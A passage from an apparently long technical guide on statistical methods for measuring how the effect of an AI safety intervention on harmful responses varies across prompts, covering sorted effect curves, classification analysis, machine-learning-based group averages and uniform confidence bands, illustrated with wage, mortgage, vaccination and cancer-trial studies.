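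A safer approach is to estimate the variance of the conditional effects. Sánchez-Becerra (2023), in *Robust inference for the treatment effect variance in experiments using machine learning*, warns that conventional intervals for this variance are also wrong when it is zero, so researchers can find differences where none exist. He derives intervals that are still valid then. *A Variance-Based Test for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026) proposes a test for the same purpose.

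Sánchez-Becerra also proved that the gain from choosing whom to treat is at most half the standard deviation of the conditional effects. In the four-group example the standard deviation is 14.4 points, so choosing which prompts get the intervention could add at most 7.2 points to the average harm reduction. The best choice here, switching it off for group D, adds 1.0 point. If the whole interval for the standard deviation were below 1 point, targeting could add at most half a point, and there would be little reason to draw the curve. These intervals are proved, but they cover only the variance and don't give a band for the curve.

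### Reporting the near-zero prompts separately

When the effects do vary but many are close to zero, the simplest remedy is to report the share of prompts with near-zero effects separately and draw the band only for the rest of the curve. The analyst should choose the limits for "near zero" in advance and keep them well away from zero. About half of the estimates for the 20 kinds of plain request in group A fall below zero by chance, so a limit at zero gives an estimated share of about 30% for effects of zero or less, when the true share is 50%. Limits of −2 and +2 points, two standard errors from zero, include 95% of these requests, so the estimated near-zero share is about 38%, compared with a true share of 40%.

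Leaving out a long flat stretch and keeping the band on either side is only partly backed by proof. The theorem of Chernozhukov and colleagues covers both the curve and the share of units below a given effect, and it lets the analyst exclude effect values at which the effect function levels off. But they describe their assumptions as ruling out flat areas altogether, so this remedy is a reasonable extension that they do not claim to have proved.

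*Generic Inference on Quantile and Quantile Effect Functions for Discrete Outcomes* suggests a related method, which inverts a band for the share of outcomes below each value to get a band for the percentiles. This works even when the outcomes are discrete, but the result is for outcomes that researchers observe. Effects are estimated, and errors in the estimates near zero would distort the shares before the analyst inverted the band.

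### Restricting the population

The developer could instead draw the curve only for prompts with some baseline risk. Without group A, the four-group curve is −10 points up to the 17th percentile, 12 points between the 17th and 67th, and 35 points above the 67th. The average rises from 9.6 to 16 points.

The theorem covers such a restriction if the developer fixes it in advance and the effect is nowhere flat among the remaining prompts. It doesn't cover restricting to the prompts on which the old model happened to fail and then measuring the effect with the same responses. Reusing the responses this way makes the intervention look better than it is. To avoid this, the developer can choose the restriction using one set of responses and estimate the curve from another.

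A restricted curve also can't show whether the intervention made safe prompts dangerous. If fine-tuning led the model to answer requests it used to refuse, those requests would be among the prompts the developer dropped. The developer should therefore also publish the average effect on the dropped prompts, with an interval.

### Other ways to resample

*Subsampling* recomputes the curve on many samples that are much smaller than the original. Small samples are noisier, so the accidental gaps between tied effects matter less. This is plausible, but Chernozhukov and colleagues mention it only as a question for future research, and nobody appears to have proved that it works for sorted effects.

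Fang and Santos give a resampling method, with a proof, for quantities that have kinks but still respond predictably to errors in each direction. A sorted list of a fixed number of group effects is one such quantity. Roughly, the analyst would decide which groups are tied, then let the bootstrap errors reorder groups only within each tie. The general theorem supports this if the analyst can identify the ties reliably in large samples. When effects are almost but not exactly equal, their guarantee needs a further condition, which the largest of several effects satisfies but a middle percentile does not. Applying the method to a whole sorted effect curve would therefore need new work.

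### Estimating the distribution directly

Other statisticians directly estimate the share of units whose effect is below a given threshold, without assuming a particular regression model. Dropping that assumption makes the problem harder. Munch and Gerds proved that, without such a model, the share generally lacks the smoothness that standard methods need, whether the effect function is sloping or flat at the threshold.

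*Kernel Smoothing of the Treatment Effect CDF* (Levy and van der Laan, 2018) replaces the sharp threshold with a gradual one, which makes standard methods usable again. But the method assumes the distribution of effects is continuous, which rules out a large group of prompts with an effect of exactly zero.

Munch and Gerds propose two estimators. One uses the fact that the share never falls as the threshold rises. They prove pointwise intervals for this estimator, but only at thresholds around which the distribution is smooth, so again not at zero when many values are exactly zero. The proof also uses a technical condition that they could not reduce to something simple to check. Halving the estimator's error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

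Their other estimator is more promising for safety data. It approximates the distribution with straight lines between *knots*, which are thresholds the analyst fixes in advance, and gives a band for all thresholds at once. The distribution has to be continuous only at the knots. A developer could therefore put knots at −2 and +2 points and none at zero, and the theorem would still hold even if the distribution jumped at zero, provided that the effect estimates improve fast enough as the sample grows. But the band covers the straight-line approximation, not the true distribution, so the jump would appear as a gradual rise between the neighboring knots.

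In simulations based on the liraglutide trial, with 1,500 to 10,000 patients, both estimators had less bias than simply sorting the estimated effects. This suggests they are worth trying on prompts, where a sample of 10,000 is realistic.

### A simulation for safety data

Whichever remedy a developer chooses, it can check the band with the simulation that Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend. The developer would start from its fitted model, set the effect to exactly zero for all prompts with a low baseline risk, and generate artificial harmful and harmless outcomes. It would then compute the band and check whether the band contains the true curve, which is known because the developer specified it. If this were repeated 500 times, a valid 90% band would usually contain the true curve in 87% to 93% of the repetitions.

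With 500 bootstrap draws each, this requires fitting the regression 250,000 times, but no new responses from the language model and no grading. The developer should also vary the size of the flat stretch and try effects that are small but not zero, because a band can perform well in one case and badly in another.

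## Which prompts or users are helped least, and which most?

The left end of a sorted effect curve may show that an intervention does little for some units, or makes things worse for them. To fix this, the developer also needs to know what those units have in common. Chernozhukov and colleagues answer this question with *classification analysis*, which has two steps:

1. Choose a percentile u below 50%, such as 10%. Put the units with effects below Δ*(u) in one group and the units with effects above Δ*(1 − u) in another.
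2. Compare the characteristics of the two groups.

The groups at the two ends of the curve are called the least and most affected. Those names could mislead in safety work, because the "least affected" prompts may be ones that got much worse. "Least helped" and "most helped" are clearer. *Understanding the Distributional Aspects of Microcredit Expansions* (2020) also compares these two groups, using people ranked by a machine-learning score, and warns that a biased score may not identify the people who are truly in each group.

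### The largest and smallest wage gaps

In the wage study, the most affected tenth are the women who earned least relative to comparable men, while the least affected tenth include some who earned more than comparable men. These results come from the second wage model, which also let the gap depend on a worker's relative pay.

| Characteristic | All women | Least affected tenth | Most affected tenth | p-value | Joint p-value |
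|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 61% | 28% | 87% | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Never married | 18% | 52% | 4% | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Potential experience, in years | 21.7 | 13.1 | 26.3 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Managerial or professional job | 55% | 67% | 38% | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Sales or office job | 31% | 19% | 42% | < 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Advanced degree | 18% | 39% | 24% | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Log hourly wage | 3.02 | 3.08 | 2.97 | 0.03 | 0.70 |

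The most affected women were about three times as likely to be married as the least affected, and they had twice as much potential experience. But only about 14% of married women were in the most affected tenth, since married women made up 87% of that tenth and 61% of all the women.

The column for all women is worth including because a characteristic can be common at both ends. Advanced degrees are an example. From the two groups alone, they seem to go with small gaps, but they are more common in both groups than among women overall. (The 24% is only about two standard errors above 18%, so this could be chance.)

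The analyst can also compare whole distributions between the most and least affected groups. For any number of years of experience, a larger share of the most affected women than of the least affected had more experience than that. Uniform bands around the two distributions confirm this pattern for experience but not for wages.

### Testing many characteristics at once

The most affected women earned roughly 10% less per hour than the least affected, with a p-value of 0.03. This means that if the two groups did not really differ, a difference at least this large would appear 3% of the time. A p-value that low would usually count as evidence of a real difference, but the study compared 33 characteristics. If the 33 tests were independent and no real differences existed, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.03 or less would be 1 − 0.97³³, or 63%.

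The joint p-value allows for this. The analyst runs the same bootstrap as for the uniform band. In each repetition, the analyst also forms the two groups again, recomputes all 33 differences, and records the largest deviation from the original differences, measured in standard errors. The joint p-value for a characteristic is the share of these recorded deviations that exceed its observed difference, also in standard errors. For the log wage it is 0.70, so the wage difference could easily be chance. Forming the groups again each time also allows for uncertainty about who belongs to them.

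The p-values in the other column are less strict. For a variable with several categories, such as marital status, they are adjusted only for the tests within that variable. Only 6 of the 33 differences have a joint p-value below 0.05, and 12 pass the less strict test, so the table does not support Chernozhukov and colleagues' statement that most of the differences are significant after adjustment.

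Testing many characteristics makes each difference harder to establish. Chen and colleagues used a simpler model to compare the 5% most and least affected women, and the groups differed by 18 years of experience, or about five standard errors. The joint p-value is nevertheless 0.09, though it would be far below 0.001 if the errors were normal. Rare characteristics, such as working in mining, are probably the reason. Hardly anyone in either group has them, so their standard errors are close to zero, and a few women who enter a group in one reweighted copy of the data can produce a huge standardized deviation. A developer would do better to choose a short list of characteristics in advance and merge rare categories.

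Chernozhukov and colleagues also recommend *step-down* tests, which are somewhat better at detecting differences. The analyst tests the largest standardized difference first, removes it if it is significant, and tests the rest against a lower threshold.

### A yes-or-no outcome

The mortgage study is closer to safety work because its outcome, like harm, is yes or no. Of the tenth of applicants for whom race mattered most, 46% had a public record of credit problems, compared with 5% of the tenth for whom it mattered least. They were also more often single (61% against 9%). Chen and colleagues found that 8 of 13 differences were jointly significant at the 5% level. The difference in self-employment was not, because its p-value was 0.02 when tested alone but 0.48 when tested jointly.

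These results depend heavily on the model. In a logit without interactions, the effect of race depends only on the applicant's baseline risk of denial, so comparing the most and least affected applicants mostly shows which characteristics predict denial for anyone.

For a safety intervention, this can reverse the answer. In the example with four groups of prompts, such a model put the prompts in a less-resourced language at the top of the curve, although the intervention made results on them worse. Those prompts would be exactly the tenth reported as most helped. The developer would conclude that the intervention works best in that language, and the p-values would not reveal the error.

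### How certain is a unit's place in its group?

The average characteristics of a group can be precise even when it is unclear which units belong to it. To express this second uncertainty, Chernozhukov and colleagues construct a confidence set for each group. A unit is in the set for the least-helped group if

(estimated effect of the unit − estimated cutoff) / standard error of the difference ≤ c

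The cutoff is the sorted effect at the chosen percentile, and c comes from the bootstrap. In large samples, a 90% set contains the whole true group with a probability of at least about 90%. Suppose the cutoff is 2 points, the standard error is 3 points for every prompt and c is 2.5. The set contains every prompt with an estimated effect of up to 9.5 points (2 + 2.5 × 3), because the data can't rule out that these prompts belong to the least-helped group.

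In the wage study, the 90% confidence set for the most affected tenth held 23% of the women, and the set for the least affected tenth held 19%. The sample had about 14,400 women, so each tenth contained about 1,440, but the sets held about 3,300 and 2,700 candidates. These sets come from a simplified model, chosen because it estimates each woman's gap more precisely, and the main model would probably give larger ones. Only one woman was in both sets, so the data separate the two ends well. The uncertainty is mainly about where each end stops and the middle begins.

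A developer could also compute an *inner* set, which contains only the units that almost certainly belong to the group. With the numbers above and the same c, it would contain the prompts with estimated effects below −5.5 points. The inner set suits expensive work, such as having clinicians review prompts one by one. The larger, outer set is better when missing a badly served prompt is worse than including an extra one, for instance when the developer can easily send prompts back to the old model.

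### What to do when effects are tied

Classification analysis can leave the least-helped and most-helped groups empty when many units have the same effect. In the four-group example, the sorted effect at the 10th percentile is −10 points and no prompt has an effect below that, so the least-helped group is empty. The most-helped group is also empty, because the sorted effect at the 90th percentile is 35 points and no prompt has a larger effect.

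An easy fix may be to use "at or below" and "at or above", as the confidence sets do. The low end then contains exactly the 10% of prompts in the less-resourced language (group D). The high end contains all the long conversations (group C), which make up 20% of the prompts rather than 10%.

The fix is also unstable. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has about an even chance of containing fewer than 100 prompts from group D. If it contains 99, the estimated cutoff jumps from −10 to 0. The least-helped "tenth" then also includes all the plain requests (group A) and makes up about half the sample.

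A better rule is to count every unit beyond the cutoff in full and give the units tied at the cutoff whatever equal weight brings the group to exactly 10%. In the sample with 99 prompts from group D, the developer spreads the remaining weight of one prompt over group A, so the 10% group's averages barely change. At the high end, each long conversation counts as half a prompt.

Suppose the developer has also recorded each prompt's subject and the age of the account that sent it. For 1,000 prompts in the stated proportions, the comparison might look like this:

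| Characteristic | All prompts | Least-helped tenth | Most-helped tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less-resourced language | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Long conversation | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| Medical question | 13% | 40% | 10% |
| Account less than a month old | 16% | 25% | 15% |
| Baseline risk | 19.4% | 30% | 50% |

The least-helped prompts are not the ones with the highest baseline risk. The difference in new accounts has a p-value of about 0.05 on its own, but the joint p-value would be about 0.38 if the developer had tested ten independent characteristics.

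The theorems behind classification analysis don't apply here because all the characteristics that determine the effect are discrete, so the developer should use ordinary tests for comparing groups. Chernozhukov and colleagues say that their results extend to a mixture of discrete and continuous characteristics, but they leave out the details.

Near-ties are a bigger problem in ordinary traffic, where almost every effect is close to zero. The 10th percentile usually falls in the flat part of the curve, so estimation error largely determines which prompts make up the least-helped tenth, and their characteristics mean little. It would be better to set the cutoff at an effect size, such as −2 points, and report how many prompts fall below it. The cutoff has to be low enough that the prompts that really got worse outnumber those that fall below it by chance.

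### Which features can the developer use?

The developer estimates each effect while holding the other characteristics of the prompt or user fixed. This measures the whole effect of an intervention only if the intervention can't change those characteristics. The language of a prompt meets this condition, but features of the response don't, because the intervention can change them.

Refusals show what can go wrong. Suppose an intervention works entirely by making the model refuse more often:

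| | Refusals | Answers | Harmful answers | Harmful share of all responses | Harmful share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts without the intervention | 400 | 600 | 300 | 30% | 50% |
| 1,000 prompts with the intervention | 800 | 200 | 100 | 10% | 50% |

The intervention reduces harm by 20 points, preventing two thirds of it. But if the developer includes "the model refused" among the characteristics, the effect is zero both among refusals, which are never harmful, and among answers, half of which are harmful with or without the intervention. The sorted effect curve is then flat at zero.

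Whether a feature is admissible can depend on when the intervention starts:

| Feature | Can the developer use it to estimate effects? |
|---|---|
| Language, subject and wording of a single prompt | Yes |
| Number of earlier messages in the conversation | Yes, if the test replays a recorded conversation and changes only the next response; no, if the intervention was on from the first message |
| Account age, language setting and past use | Yes, if recorded before the intervention started |
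| Length, tone or refusal in the response | No |
| The user's reply, or whether the user returns the next week | No |

How much a user has used the model in the past probably matters a great deal. In the earlier example, where the intervention halves the risk on every prompt, a person who sends only one prompt gains the least, even though the intervention works equally well on everybody's prompts. The developer should measure use before the intervention starts, because people may use a model less if it refuses more.

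The rule is looser for the second step, which only describes the groups. The wage study compared wages across the groups, even though wages were the outcome. A developer could likewise report how often the model refused in each group, as long as it states whether the intervention was on and treats the figure as a description.

The wage study also shows how hard the strict rule can be to follow. Its regression compares women with men in the same occupation and industry, but being a woman may affect which jobs a person gets. The estimates leave out any part of the wage gap that arises this way. That is defensible when the goal is only to describe the gap, but a developer who wants to know what an intervention did needs an estimate of its causal effect.

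### Why a common feature need not be the cause

In the table for the four-group example, 40% of the least-helped prompts are medical questions, compared with 10% of the most-helped. This gap could arise even if the subject of a prompt doesn't influence the effect, if people who write in the less-resourced language ask more medical questions. The average effect would still be 5.1 points for medical prompts and 10.3 points for the rest, because more of the medical prompts would be in the language where the intervention backfires. Retraining the model on medical questions in English might then not help at all.

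Comparing medical and other prompts within each language would show whether topic matters apart from language. The developer could also translate the least-helped prompts into English and measure the effect again. If the effect rose from −10 points to about the level of similar English prompts, language would be the likely cause.

Such experiments are much harder with people. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest that their results could reflect a stronger career orientation among young, highly educated, never-married women in managerial jobs. The same table could arise if employers paid married women less, expecting them to have children, and classification analysis can't distinguish between these explanations.

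The comparison can only include recorded features. In the first section's example, Intervention B raised the risk on the 100 prompts in which the user described a delusion. Suppose the developer records only language and subject, and each of B's three groups of prompts is spread evenly across all combinations of the two. Every combination then has the same average effect, 10 points, so the curve is flat and the developer can't identify a least-helped group from the data.

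Reading the harmful responses could still reveal the problem. Delusions are involved in 30 of the 300 expected harmful responses (10%) without the intervention, and in 55 of 200 (27.5%) with it. A reviewer who noticed the increase could start recording whether each prompt describes a delusion. The developer should then estimate the effects again on new prompts, because the original prompts will tend to confirm a pattern that was found in them.

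## What if the effects are predicted by machine learning?

A developer that records only the language and subject of each prompt can't discover a problem with prompts about delusions, but it might if it uses a machine-learning model that takes in the whole text. The model's input is usually an *embedding*, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Nobody can write down the correct regression for so many features, and if the features outnumber the prompts, an ordinary regression doesn't have a unique solution.

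### Why sorting the predictions gives the wrong curve

Neural networks can make predictions from thousands of features, and so can random forests, which average many decision trees. A developer could use either to predict the harm reduction for every prompt and then sort the predictions. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* that such predictions can be biased and noisy. Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val, two of the paper's four authors, helped to develop the sorted effects method, and they say its uniform bands work only with traditional regression estimators.

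The number of features is the main difficulty. Suppose there are N units and d features, and m measures how smoothly the effect varies with the features. In the worst case, the error in the estimated effects shrinks no faster than N^(−m/(2m + d)). With m = 2, halving the error takes about six times as much data if there is one feature, and 4,096 times as much if there are 20. The problem is milder if the effect depends on only a few of the features, but the developer can't test whether it does.

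Noise alone can produce a convincing curve, as it did for the 20 kinds of plain request. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated an experiment on 1,000 units in which the treatment had no effect on any unit. A random forest trained on half of the units still predicted effects that differed from unit to unit. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2017) sorted such predictions into groups, and the group averages were far from the true value of zero. Predictions can also vary too little, because many methods pull them toward the average to reduce noise.

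### Using the predictions only as scores

Chernozhukov and colleagues propose treating each predicted effect as a *score* that may or may not be informative, and measuring the effects on other data. A developer would first run an experiment in which chance decides whether each prompt gets the intervention, and would then take these steps:

1. Split the prompts at random into a training part and a measurement part.
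2. Use the training part to fit any machine-learning model that predicts a prompt's harm reduction, S(x), and its chance of a harmless response without the intervention, B(x).
3. Leave the model unchanged and compute S(x) and B(x) for the prompts in the measurement part.
4. Use the graded responses in the measurement part to estimate how the effect varies with the score.

This *sample splitting* works because the responses in the measurement part did not influence the scores. If the model has learned only noise, prompts with high and low scores will show about the same harm reduction. For this to hold, a developer with several prompts from each user should keep each user's prompts in the same part. Otherwise the model could learn a user's habits from the training part and use them to score that user's prompts in the measurement part.

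The approach has three outputs: a test for variation, a set of group averages and a comparison of characteristics.

### A test for any variation

The *best linear predictor* is the straight line that best relates the true effect to the score:

predicted effect = β₁ + β₂ × (S(x) − average score), where β₂ = Cov(Δ(x), S(x)) / Var(S(x))

β₁ is the average harm reduction. The slope β₂ is the fraction of a predicted difference that actually occurs, on average. It is 1 if the scores are exactly right, and 0 if they are pure noise or if every prompt has the same effect. A slope clearly different from zero shows that the effects vary and that the score captures some of the variation. A slope near zero may mean that the effects vary little or that they vary in ways the model failed to learn.

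The analyst estimates the slope with a regression on the measurement part:

Y = a + b × B(x) + β₁(T − π) + β₂(T − π)(S(x) − average score) + error

Y is 1 for a harmless response and 0 for a harmful one, T is 1 if the prompt got the intervention, and π is the probability of getting it. T − π averages zero for any kind of prompt, so errors in B(x) make β₂ less precise but don't bias it in large samples. A regression that uses T instead of T − π gives the right average effect but usually the wrong slope, even in a randomized experiment.

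The slope can be far below 1. Chernozhukov and colleagues analyzed an experiment with 5,551 households in Morocco, where a lender had begun offering small loans in randomly chosen villages. For the amount borrowed, the slope was 0.24 with one method and 0.39 with another. When the first method predicted that the program would increase one household's borrowing by 1,000 dirhams more than another's, the actual difference between the two effects was about 240 dirhams on average.

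The analyst can also use the same regression to train the model, by choosing the functions B and S that make the errors in this equation smallest. S then comes as close as possible to the true effects, although nobody observes an individual effect. In simulations with 500 units, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that training the model this way reduced the error in predicted effects by 21 to 44%, compared with predicting the outcomes and subtracting.

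### Group averages and group characteristics

*Sorted group average treatment effects*, or *GATES*, are the average effects in groups that the analyst forms by score:

γₖ = average of Δ(x) among the units whose score falls in group k

With five equal groups, the estimate of γ₁ is the rate of harm without the intervention minus the rate with it, among the fifth of measured prompts with the lowest scores. If the analyst has fixed the groups in advance, the standard theory for a difference between two rates applies. Including B(x) in a regression makes the estimate more precise.

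The third output is a classification analysis, which Chernozhukov and colleagues abbreviate to *CLAN*. The analyst averages some characteristic within each group k to get δₖ, then reports δ₅ − δ₁, the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring fifths. The model need not have used that characteristic. This is useful with embeddings, because a single number in an embedding rarely has a plain meaning. A developer could rank the prompts using a model that takes embeddings as input, then compare the groups by language, subject and length.

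### How a GATES curve differs from a sorted effect curve

A sorted effect curve plots the true effects by percentile, while a GATES curve plots the average effect in each group of units after a model has ranked and grouped them by predicted effect. If the ranking were perfect, γₖ, the average effect in group k, would equal the average height of the sorted effect curve over that group's percentiles.

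The earlier example with four groups of prompts shows what happens when the ranking is worse. The true effects were −10 points for requests in a less-resourced language, 0 for plain requests, 12 for indirect requests and 35 for long conversations. The table gives the GATES for three rankings. The second ranking comes from the logit without interactions, which wrongly put the less-resourced language at the top.

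| Fifth of prompts, by score | Perfect ranking | Logit without interactions | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | −5 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 9.6 |
| Fourth | 12 | 23.5 | 9.6 |
| Highest | 35 | 12.5 | 9.6 |

Even with the perfect ranking, averaging over fifths understates the harm. The lowest fifth averages −5 points because half its prompts have an effect of −10 and the other half have an effect of 0. Dividing the prompts into tenths would show the full −10, but each estimate would use half as many prompts.

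The logit's GATES curve falls at the end, which a sorted effect curve can never do. The fall shows the developer that something is wrong with the top of the ranking. The best linear predictor's slope is about 1.0 in this example despite the mistake, so a slope of 1 doesn't prove that the ranking is right.

The random ranking gives a flat curve, although the true effects range from −10 to 35. A flat GATES curve can therefore mean that the effects are equal or that the model ranks them poorly.

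Apart from sampling error, these errors can only raise the GATES for the lowest-scoring fifth above the true average for the least-helped fifth, because no other fifth of the prompts can have a lower average effect. A clearly negative GATES for the lowest-scoring fifth means that the intervention makes results worse on at least some prompts, but if the GATES is positive, the intervention may still do harm on prompts that the model ranked too high.

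In their *Online Appendix of “Fisher-Schultz Lecture”* (2023), Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest sorting the group averages when they don't rise from each group to the next. They prove that sorting never increases the largest error relative to a perfect ranking, and may reduce it. For the logit, sorting cuts the largest error from 22.5 points to 11.5. But it also hides the drop that showed the ranking was faulty, so a developer should publish the unsorted averages too.

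### Repeating the split

Because the split is random, two analysts with the same data can get different answers. An analyst might also try several splits and, perhaps unintentionally, favor one that confirms what they expected. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure, typically 250 times, and report the median estimate, the median lower and upper confidence limits, and the median p-value.

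The median interval's confidence level is less certain. In 2017, Chernozhukov and colleagues counted the median of many 95% intervals as only a 90% interval, and doubled the median p-value. They no longer recommend these adjustments, because the unadjusted versions were already conservative in their simulations. In two simulations in the appendix, the median of nominal 95% intervals contained the target 98.2% and 99.5% of the time. The proof for the unadjusted versions assumes that a median over splits is more stable than the result from a single split. They consider this plausible and found no counterexample, but they have no simple general conditions that guarantee it.

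Imai and Li (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning*, propose *cross-fitting* as an alternative. The analyst divides the data into several parts, measures effects on each part with a model trained on the others, and combines the results. Imai and Li derive a standard error that accounts for the randomness of the split, and their intervals were less conservative in simulations. They also provide tests of whether all the group averages are equal and whether they rise with the score. Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in their reply to comments on their paper, welcome such alternatives and say that their own work is "only scratching the surface".

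Every split trains a different model, so the medians describe a typical model. A developer that plans to use one particular model to decide which prompts get the intervention should instead freeze that model and test it on fresh prompts.

### Where did vaccination incentives work in India?

The main application is an experiment with the government of Haryana, a state in northern India where many children start their vaccinations but never finish them. Chernozhukov and colleagues studied the most effective of 75 combinations of measures. Parents got text-message reminders and phone credit that increased with each vaccination, and well-connected villagers were recruited to spread information. This combination was also the most expensive, so the government wanted to know where to use it.

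The researchers compared 25 villages that received this package with 78 that did not. In an average month, 10.1 children per village got the measles vaccine with the package, compared with 7.3 without it. The researchers trained models on 36 characteristics of the villages, using two thirds of the data for training and one third for measurement in each of 250 splits. The two best models had slopes of 1.05 and 0.90, both clearly above zero. These are the results for the better of the two, with 95% intervals for the effects:

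| | Lowest-scoring fifth of villages | Highest-scoring fifth of villages |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on measles vaccinations per month | −8.0 (−13.4 to −2.6) | +13.2 (8.2 to 18.7) |
| Vaccinations per month without the package | 12.6 | 2.4 |
| Older children who had the measles vaccine by 15 months | 24% | 13% |
| Vaccinations per dollar, with and without the package | 0.033 and 0.047 | 0.036 and 0.035 |

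The difference between the two fifths is 21.6 vaccinations a month, nearly eight times the average effect of 2.8. The other model gave a similar difference, 18.1. Only characteristics related to past vaccination consistently differed between the two fifths. The package worked best where few children had been vaccinated before, and it seems to have backfired where more had been. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest that small payments and social pressure may have displaced parents' own motivation in those villages, but the data can't confirm this.

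On average, the package delivered fewer vaccinations per dollar than doing nothing extra, but in the two highest-scoring fifths, the researchers could not detect a difference in cost-effectiveness.

The sample is small for such strong conclusions. With 25 treated villages, each fifth contains only about five of them, and each split measures effects on a third of the data. The large-sample approximations behind the intervals may therefore be poor. Chernozhukov and colleagues note that finding variation in effects without knowing where to look takes a larger sample than estimating an average effect, and they advise researchers to name in advance any characteristic they consider important.

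### When the analyst chooses the group after seeing the results

Dividing the scores into fifths is arbitrary. The highest 12% of scores might show a much larger effect than the highest 20%, and an analyst who can see the whole curve will naturally report the most impressive group. An ordinary confidence interval for that group is misleading because the group was chosen after seeing the results. The same problem arises when an analyst picks a percentile after looking at a sorted effect curve.

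Li and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning*, which they revised in November, solve this problem with a uniform band. Let Ψ(q) be the average effect among the share q of units with the highest scores. The groups are nested, so the top 10% is part of the top 20%, and Ψ(1) is the overall average. Li and Imai compute a margin C(q) such that, in large samples,

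probability that Ψ(q) ≥ estimate of Ψ(q) − C(q) for every q = 95%

Because the lower limits hold for all group sizes simultaneously, they also hold for whichever size the developer picks. The developer could choose the group with the highest lower limit, or the largest group whose lower limit is above 5 points. To find prompts that the intervention harms, the developer reverses the ranking and the sign of the effect.

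The calculation starts by giving every unit a rough effect of its own. If half of the prompts get the intervention, a harmful response without it counts as +2, a harmful response with it as −2, and a harmless response as 0. The average of these numbers is the harm reduction. The analyst then adds them up from the highest score to the lowest. The error in this running total behaves much like a random walk, with corrections for the uncertain cutoff and for the fixed number of treated units. A computer simulates 10,000 such walks and finds the narrowest band of a certain shape that contains 95% of them:

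C(q) = s × (c₀ + c₁ × √r(q)) / (q × √n)

Here, s is the standard deviation of the rough effects, r(q) is the share of their total variation that comes from the top group, n is the number of measured units, and the simulation determines c₀ and c₁. Dividing by q makes the band very wide for small groups. Unlike the bootstrap for regression-based curves, this procedure never refits the model.

In an example with 2,500 units, the uniform bands were on average 39 to 46% wider than the pointwise bands for groups of 5% or more. In 1,000 simulated experiments of that size, the 95% pointwise bands covered the whole curve only 87 to 88% of the time, depending on the model that produced the scores. The uniform bands covered it about 97% of the time.

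### What the band assumes

Li and Imai assume that the units are a random sample from the population of interest, that treatment is randomly assigned, and that one unit's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. The score must be continuous so that there are no ties, but the analyst can break ties by adding a little random noise. The average effect must change continuously along the ranking, and the outcomes must have finite variance, as yes-or-no outcomes always do. The predictions don't have to be correct, and the effects don't have to rise with the score.

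These assumptions suit safety data better than those behind the sorted effects band, because the theory allows the effect to be exactly zero along most of the ranking. The prompts are ranked before anyone looks at the measured responses, so noise in those responses can't produce a false ordering. The theory is still a large-sample result, so results for a group with only a few harmful responses call for caution.

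If a model separated the four groups of prompts perfectly, the average effect would still jump from one group to the next, even if random noise were added to break ties within a group. Imai and Li proved that their intervals for GATES can fail when the effect jumps exactly at a cutoff. A less accurate model would mix the groups near their boundaries, which should make the jumps more gradual.

### Did any subgroup benefit from a failed cancer drug?

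Li and Imai applied their band to an old trial of diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic estrogen, in men with advanced prostate cancer. They compared 125 patients on the highest dose with 127 on a placebo. On average the drug shortened survival by 0.3 months, which was not statistically significant, but researchers had long suspected that it helped some patients.

Li and Imai trained four models on 103 patients, using 13 characteristics such as age, weight and tumor size, and measured effects on the other 149. For each model they chose the group with the highest lower limit:

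| Model | Share of patients selected | Estimated gain in survival, in months | 90% lower limit, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, a sum of many small decision trees | 24.8% | 29.5 | 1.58 |
| Causal Tree, a single decision tree | 17.4% | 43.4 | 0.62 |
| Causal Forest, an average of many trees | 27.5% | 22.0 | −4.02 |
| LASSO, a regression that drops weak features | 100% | −3.5 | −13.72 |

For two of the models, Causal Tree and BART, there was still a benefit after accounting for the confidence band. Causal Tree selected patients younger than 71.5 with no history of cardiovascular disease, while the patients BART selected had larger and more advanced tumors than average.

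But the evidence is weak. The groups contain only 37 and 26 patients, and the lower limits are barely above zero even though the estimates are very large. Each band has a 10% risk of error, so with four models the risk of at least one error could be as high as 40%. Li and Imai could have kept the total risk at or below 10% by using a 97.5% band for each model. Both lower limits would then probably fall below zero, since this would happen if BART's band were 6% wider and the Causal Tree's 2% wider. A developer that compares several models should either make this correction or choose one model before looking at the measurement data.

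### Targeting curves

A related graph shows how much better an intervention works for the highest-scoring units than for everyone. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, define the *targeting operator characteristic*, or *TOC*, as

TOC(q) = average effect among the share q with the highest scores − average effect among all units

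This is Li and Imai's curve moved down by the overall average, so it always ends at zero. With a perfect ranking of the four groups of prompts, the curve is at 25.4 points for the top fifth, 11.6 for the top half and 0 for everyone. If the score carries no information about the effects, the curve is zero throughout.

Yadlowsky and colleagues summarize the curve by the area under it, which gives a single test of whether the score identifies units that benefit more than average. The plain area gives most weight to the very top of the ranking, so it suits an intervention that helps only a few units. The *Qini coefficient* multiplies TOC(q) by q before taking the area, which weights the top and bottom equally. Yadlowsky and colleagues found no significant variation in effects in two large trials of blood-pressure treatment, but strong evidence of variation for some of the advertising campaigns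 in a marketing trial. Their intervals for the TOC curve are pointwise, but Li and Imai show how to convert the band they developed into a uniform band for that curve.

The method works for any score, including a simple prediction of baseline risk. This is useful because a developer usually has far more data on how often a model fails than on how an intervention changes the failures. In the four-group example, ranking by baseline risk does as well as a perfect ranking for the top fifth, which consists entirely of long conversations. For the top 30%, ranking by baseline risk adds the prompts in the less-resourced language, and the average effect is 20 points, compared with 27 for a perfect ranking.

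## What changes when the same prompt can be run with and without the intervention?

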